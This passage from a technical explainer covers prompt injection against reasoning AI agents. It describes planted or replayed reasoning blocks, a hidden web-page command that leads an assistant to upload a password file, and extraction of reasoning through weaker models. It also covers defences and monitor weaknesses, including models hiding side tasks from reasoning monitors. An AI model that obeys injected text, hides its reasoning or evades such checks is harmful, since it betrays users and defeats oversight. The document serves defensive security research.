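Here τₙ is the reasoning in block n, H is the hash function, ∥ joins values together, and the salts are extra inputs. The result, aₙ₊₁, goes into the protected part of the next block. Each block then depends on the user, the session and the block before it, so an attacker would need a whole session rather than a single block. To let applications delete old blocks, the provider would keep a small fingerprint of the full set and could use it to verify the remaining blocks.

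The paper also proposes that the server accept each block only once. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because an application that manages its own history resends the old blocks with every request.

### Blocks that are already public

New checks don't protect blocks published before the checks existed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old encryption keys and refuse every block that depends on them. Nobody could then get a provider's models to reveal the reasoning in those blocks, but customers with paused jobs would lose their stored reasoning too. A provider could issue new blocks to these customers after confirming that they owned the original sessions. It could also revoke individual blocks that appear in suspicious replays, but it would have to detect the replays first.

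Users can remove the blocks before they publish a session. The researchers also advise against keeping raw transcripts with these blocks in shared repositories, even if someone has cleaned the visible text. Deleting a published file doesn't remove other people's copies, so its owner should also replace any passwords or keys the agent handled.

Deleting the blocks also protects someone who continues a stranger's session, because it removes any instruction hidden in the reasoning. The model then has only the visible record, so it may repeat work or lose its reasons for rejecting an approach. For Claude, deleting all the blocks is simplest, because Anthropic doesn't allow developers to remove a block from between two that they keep.

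### What the providers changed

All the providers acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who could no longer launch the same attacks afterwards. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer reproduce the Codeforces results. They don't specify which of the providers' changes stopped each attack.

Anthropic has given the most detail about its changes, which it made mainly to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic, people had extracted reasoning by editing the conversation before a block so that Claude would print the reasoning in it. A check that Anthropic calls preserved thinking now compares the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages with those that originally preceded the block. A separate rule limits some models' blocks to the account that produced them or to linked accounts, such as others in the same organisation. Anthropic gives shared and leaked transcripts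 as one reason for this rule.

| Model | Check of the preceding text | Blocks limited to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |

The server drops a block from the wrong account without returning an error, and the model answers without that reasoning. If the preceding text has changed, the server normally returns an error stating that the block belongs to a different conversation and usually identifying what changed. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* distinguishes this from the error for a damaged or altered signature. The option to drop mismatched blocks doesn't apply to blocks with invalid signatures.

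Under these rules, what happens to the poisoned railway session would depend on which model produced the hidden block. If it was Fable 5.2, the server would drop the block on the victim's account. If it was Opus 5.5, the block would pass the account rule, but on a new account the server would detect that the text before it had changed. The attacker could avoid this mismatch by getting the model to accept the instruction within the same session that the attacker later publishes, but the text that planted the instruction would then have to stay in the visible history, where a scanner could find it. On an Opus 5.5 account from before 31 August, neither check applies by default.

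Anthropic also limits which models can read which blocks. The table shows the rules on Anthropic's own interface, based on its guide and its page on preserved thinking.

| Block written by | Haiku 5.5 can read it | Sonnet 5.5 can read it | Opus 5.5 can read it | Fable 5.1 can read it | Fable 5.2 can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
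| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Among the newer models, a weaker model can't read a stronger one's blocks, though a stronger model can often read a weaker one's. This restriction prevents the kind of extraction that used Haiku to reveal Opus's reasoning. It does less against hidden injections, because both demonstrations of those moved a block from a weaker model to a stronger one. Every current Claude model can still read Haiku 4.5's blocks, so protection against a planted block from that model depends on the other checks.

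The older models, including the pair in the original extraction (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8), still read one another's blocks, so something other than the compatibility rules must have stopped that attack. Anthropic mentions improved classifiers, programs that detect attempts at distillation. It also has a form of revocation, in which it can leave a block out of a request to its newer models if the account that produced the block is no longer in good standing.

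Enforcement of the text check can vary when a developer reaches Claude through another company. OpenRouter reports that only some of the providers behind its service enforce the check for Fable 5.1, and the others could start at any time. When the check fails, OpenRouter passes the error to the developer and doesn't remove the reasoning blocks itself. Replacing the whole history with one summary doesn't trigger the check, but summarising older messages while keeping recent ones with their reasoning can trigger it.

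Under OpenAI's narrower published rules, its models reuse reasoning only within a family, which would rule out moving reasoning from o4-mini to GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol belong to the same family, so this rule alone wouldn't stop Luna from revealing Sol's reasoning. From GPT-6.2 on, if a developer rewrites a tool result, the server also removes the reasoning that came after it.

The rules from Google on returning Gemini's encrypted reasoning keep it complete and unaltered, but they wouldn't detect an unaltered block from another account.

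### What binding can't fix

Binding determines where a block is valid, but the model can still read it. An attacker can leave a conversation unchanged and add a request at the end for the model to repeat its earlier reasoning. The block is still valid because the account, the model and the preceding text all match. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend training models to refuse such requests even when the block is valid. They also warn users not to rely on encrypted reasoning to protect secrets.

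The same limit applies to injected instructions. If the hidden command on the page leads the railway assistant to plan the upload, the block containing the plan is genuine and in the right conversation, so it passes every check on the next request.

Anthropic advises developers to put a file only in a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. The file is then correctly labelled when the model first reads it. The model must still recognise any instruction in it as untrusted while reasoning, because later checks of the reasoning block won't test whether the model decided correctly.

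## Using reasoning to resist and detect injections

The model reasons about the railway page before acting on it, and developers try to use that step for defence. They can train the model to work out who gave each instruction, or let it reason for longer. Whoever controls the reasoning channel can add a reminder of the user's task to it, and a second model can check the reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the task.

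### Working out who gave the instruction

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The model first learns from examples whose reasoning cites the relevant rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a second model, given the rules, judges compliant. The rules are mostly about harmful requests, so this training doesn't teach the model to distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in a web page.

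Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the instruction hierarchy in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They object that deliberative alignment covers a fixed set of safety categories. Their models learn the more general habit of comparing the system message with the user's request and following the system message if the two conflict. A developer can then change the rules by editing the system message, without retraining the model.

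The training set has 7,192 examples. In one, the system message requires at least eight highlighted passages, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. For half of the examples, another model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system message, in this case by asking for an answer without special formatting. A short program checks whether the answer follows the system message, and the model's reward depends on the result. The system message also includes a hint to think step by step about how the two messages relate.

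Qwen3-8B scored 25.1% on the conflicts in IHEval with reasoning off and 34.8% with it on. The hint raised the score to 46.5%, and the training raised it to 63.5%. Training without reasoning reached only 45.3%, so the reasoning contributed to the gain. After training, 91.5% of the reasoning traces explicitly discussed how the system and user messages related, up from 68.1%.

The researchers then tried attacks from TensorTrust, a game in which players try to get past a model that guards a password. The training data contained no attacks. These are the attack success rates.

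| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | With the hint and safety rules | After training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.3% | 55.9% | 49.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6% | 51.3% | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.7% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 58.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Turning reasoning on reduced the attack success rate by 18 to 21 percentage points on every model. Training helped the four Qwen models further but made Phi easier to attack. Phi's score for handling legitimate messages also rose from 33.3% to 71.7%, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the extra successful attacks to this trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

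Reasoning did not help against every kind of attack. Qwen3.6-35B complied with 3.3% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak collection with reasoning off and 29.7% with it on. But with reasoning off, it also accepted only 60.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 97.6% with it on. Much of its apparent safety without reasoning therefore came from refusing indiscriminately.

### The railway page, step by step

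A model that reasons well about sources might go through the railway request like this:

1. The user wants a summary of the page.
2. The page contains a command to find a password file and upload it.
3. The command arrived in a tool result, so whoever controls the website wrote it.
4. A web page can't authorise an upload, and the summary doesn't need one.
5. The answer should therefore contain the summary and a warning about the command.

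Most of the protection depends on the third step. Role confusion would make the model get this step wrong, however well it ranks the sources. Zheng and colleagues' main experiments don't test this step much, because they use only two sources, each in its own correctly marked message.

Reasoning can even introduce the error. Zhan and colleagues tested fake message boundaries typed as ordinary text, and Qwen3-8B resisted them better with its reasoning suppressed. In Ye and colleagues' tests, one model started from the correct rule and reasoned its way to a made-up exception.

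The fourth step gives the model a second chance to catch an injection. Summarising a page doesn't require an upload, so the model can treat one as suspicious even if it is unsure who asked for it. This works less well when the user's own task includes uploads.

### Letting the model reason for longer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. In the injection test, they gave a model a factual question and a web page containing both the answer and added instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Adding more of these instructions made the attack stronger. As the models reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

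Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to produce forbidden content, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages at the three levels in between were all around 16, so the benefit did not grow steadily.

More reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was clear. For requests that might break the rules, attackers kept finding versions that sounded acceptable, and there was little evidence that extra reasoning helped. An instruction to output "COMPROMISED" in answer to a factual question is obviously out of place, but a web page that gives a believable reason for sending a file is closer to the unclear cases.

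Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely. It must divide its input into parts to distinguish data from instructions. There must be rules about what is allowed, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. According to the paper, extra reasoning helps with the last requirement, and the experiments don't address the other three. The experiments therefore don't test role confusion.

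Attackers can also try to get a model to reason less. The researchers found that this worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They point out that the provider can detect such attacks by flagging unusually short reasoning times.

### What changes when the trace is exposed

Later in 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*). They controlled the length of the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue if it stopped too early, and by closing the reasoning and asking for the final answer if it reached the limit.

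Each injection example consisted of a main instruction, some data and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. When the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of hidden instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a sentence in the prompt that told the model not to follow instructions in the data, which the model recognised and applied better when it reasoned for longer. This agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' view that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has.

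The researchers then scored the reasoning trace instead of the answer, counting a failure whenever the trace contained the unwanted content. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less secure. A 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series saw its score fall from about 90% to below 20% over the same range.

The paper explains this with a simple inequality. Suppose each new token has at least a probability p of introducing unwanted content into a trace that has none so far. The probability that a trace of L tokens contains some is then at least:

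1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 0.01%, this gives about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The calculation assumes the risk per token never falls below p, which may be wrong once a model has generated a decision to ignore the instruction. The measure is also strict, because a trace that quotes a hostile instruction in order to reject it could count as a failure.

The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that longer reasoning led to safer answers to injections. Wu and colleagues accept that unwanted content in the trace matters less for injection, since the attacker wants to change the model's actions, not its reasoning. Such content matters much more if it includes a secret and the attacker can read the trace. Showing the railway assistant's trace to the user would not make the upload more likely, but it could help attackers indirectly by giving them real traces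 to imitate when forging their own.

Tool calls are the exception, since a call takes effect as soon as the software runs it and a safe answer afterwards can't undo it. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call tools from inside their reasoning, then counted unsafe calls. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The test only simulated tool use, and the researchers say it still needs to be repeated on commercial models. An agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, as the railway assistant does, has the same weakness in principle, because each extra round is another chance to make a bad call.

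*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training, which would explain why the benefit varies so much. It also reports that models that were already robust gained the most. If this is right, a provider can't use longer reasoning as a substitute for training against attacks. Outside injection, longer reasoning can make jailbreaks more likely to succeed. Fortune (2025) describes research in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

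### Injection figures with and without thinking

The system cards that companies publish with new models now include injection tests, but few show how thinking affects the results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares a browser agent with and without thinking in 129 environments. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model was thinking and never when it wasn't.

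This difference is too small to show that thinking is harmful. It is also weak evidence about the model's own resistance, because the safeguards blocked almost every attack. With thinking on and no safeguards, the attack success rate was 31.5%, compared with 50.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. All three models had thinking on, so the differences between them must have other causes, such as training.

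In Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of injection attacks varied widely by task. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

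Newer Claude models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, using 1,804 attacks that worked on several models in public competitions. All the models in the comparison used extended thinking.

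| Model | Success after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in tasks with a graphical interface, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

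Attack success rates from different dates aren't directly comparable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts in July. In September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Schneier welcomes the progress but holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case.

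TechRepublic reports that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

The best evidence that reasoning itself makes injections less likely to succeed comes from open models and o1, where researchers changed the amount of reasoning and little else. Outsiders can't fully repeat that experiment on Anthropic's strongest current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, because both reject requests to turn thinking off, but they could still compare effort settings.

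### A reminder inside the reasoning

An operator can write part of the model's reasoning instead of letting it reason for longer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu et al., 2025) describes how to do this without changing the model. The operator inserts a sentence at any point in the reasoning, and the model continues from there. A person can write the sentence, or another model can generate it from the task. The researchers found that the model attended more strongly to the inserted words than to instructions in the prompt.

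The method relies on the model's trust in text in its reasoning channel, which is also what makes forged reasoning dangerous. In the railway example, the software could wait until the page has arrived, open the reasoning channel and write that the user asked only for a summary and that the page is material to summarise. The model would then start its reasoning from that correct account. With think tags, the software would add one sentence after the opening tag. In Harmony, it would open a message on the `analysis` channel and begin it with the same sentence.

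Only someone who controls the reasoning channel can insert a reminder of the user's task there. This includes anyone who runs an open model and companies that host one for others. Anthropic doesn't let customers write in the reasoning channel of current Claude models, but they can repeat the task in an ordinary message after the web page, which is the sandwich defence. The provider could insert reminders for everyone, but it would have to work out each user's task from the conversation.

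The operator's software should build the reminder only from trusted messages. If it copied the page's title or a file name into the reminder, it would put outside text into the reasoning channel. A fixed reminder can also be wrong for the task. If a user says "do what the email asks", a reminder that the email is only material to summarise would stop the assistant from doing what the user asked.

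Training models to distrust planted reasoning would probably weaken this defence too. A model that recognises planted passages, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did in Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' tests, might also discount a helpful reminder. Operators also need to record which sentences they inserted, or someone reading the trace later could take a reminder as evidence that the model had understood the task.

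A test of whether reminding a model of the user's task helps it resist injections has to separate the reminder's meaning from the effect of adding any text. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how models interpret "some" and "or", inserts a fixed sentence about the speaker's intention at the start of the model's reasoning or just before its end. For comparison, it inserts a neutral sentence about careful reasoning and a sentence about strict logic, each the same length in tokens as the first. An injection test could compare the reminder with a neutral sentence in the same way. If both reduced attacks equally, the reminder's content would not be what helped.

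### A second model that checks the agent

A model that has already accepted an injected instruction is poorly suited to detecting its own mistake. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses another model to check for such mistakes. AlignmentCheck is an experimental part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of security tools that Meta uses in its own products (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025, *LlamaFirewall*).

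After each action, the checker receives the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the newest action with the reasoning behind it. It decides whether that action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its instructions are to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, so an action loosely related to the task passes. If the checker finds a problem, the software can stop the agent.

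In one of Meta's examples, a user wants an agent to buy Halloween items. A search result contains an instruction to start over and list the apartments saved in another application. The agent writes that the user has changed the request and calls the apartment tool. The checker flags the call because apartments are unrelated to the shopping.

The rest of the record shows that the agent fetches the user's messages with a tool, which helps explain its mistake, since the real request and the injection both arrived as tool results. Ranking tool output below user messages would not have separated them. The checker could still detect the problem because the software gave it the user's goal separately.

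### How well AlignmentCheck works

Meta tested the checker on 600 scenarios, half of them with an attack, covering seven injection techniques and eight kinds of harm. Llama 4 Maverick, used as the checker, detected over 83% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the harmless cases. Much smaller models raised false alarms more often.

The researchers also ran it on recorded AgentDojo sessions, in which ten models had done the same tasks with and without an attack. They combined it with PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for typical jailbreak wording in user messages and tool output.

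| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped about 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. It therefore wrongly flagged almost one in ten of the harmless sessions that would have completed their task, about four times the false-alarm rate in Meta's own scenarios.

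Even the lower false-alarm rate would cause problems in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains an attack. In 100,000 sessions, the checker would detect 83 of the 100 attacks and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Stopping the agent at every alarm would be hard to justify. Asking the user to confirm the action would be less disruptive, but most of the requests would be unnecessary.

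The recorded sessions favour the defender because the attacks were written before the checker existed. They also use a single style of attack and give only limited evidence about reading reasoning. The record of the AgentDojo session that Meta prints contains tool calls but no reasoning text. The user had asked the agent to visit two websites, and the checker flagged a call to a third. A checker that receives only the request and the actions can detect such an obvious deviation.

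Each check also takes time. The two checks shown for that session took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, so an agent that makes 50 tool calls could need an extra minute.

### When reading the trace helps

Reasoning helps most in detecting an injection when the agent's action looks harmless by itself. A request to a web address might be part of planning a trip or might send private data to an attacker, and the agent's stated reason can show which. Chennabasappa and colleagues observe that agents often write down their reasons, for instance that they are transferring money because a website told them to.

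The checker needs the raw trace to use this evidence, and if the model is hosted, only the provider has that trace. A checker that reads a summary may miss the sentence that explains an upload, though it can still compare the upload with the user's request.

The reasoning also has to reflect what the model then does. A checker that read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the access code in Kariyappa and Suh's test. Such a checker could also raise a false alarm when a model considers a bad action at length and then rejects it. AlignmentCheck reduces both problems by judging the chosen action together with the reasoning.

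Newer models may make injections harder to detect from reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its own thinking and at completing secret side tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also do so when an attacker's text on a page tells it to hide something. Training a model to show the expected distrust of each source in its reasoning could also make that reasoning less useful as evidence.

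The checker is a language model that reads text influenced by an attacker, so an injection can target it too. Meta gives it only the agent's reasoning and actions, without the tool results, and scans this input with PromptGuard first. But if the agent quotes a command hidden in a page or repeats the page's justification for it, those words still reach the checker in the agent's reasoning. The checker should treat them as evidence about the agent and never as a reason to approve the action.

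Leaving out tool results makes some actions harder to check. When the user asks the agent to do what an email says, the checker needs the email to decide whether an action is appropriate. Without it, the checker has to rely on the agent's account of the email, which the attacker may have changed. The rule about giving the benefit of the doubt also lets through attacks that resemble the task. For example, an instruction to back up a presentation while editing it, as in Panfilov and colleagues' demonstration, could pass as loosely related work.

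Anthropic's products use checks that don't depend on the reasoning trace, so a developer who can't read the reasoning can build something similar. According to the September card, many of these products scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts. Claude Code's default permission mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. For the railway assistant, the scan would look for the hidden command in the page, and the classifier would examine the upload.
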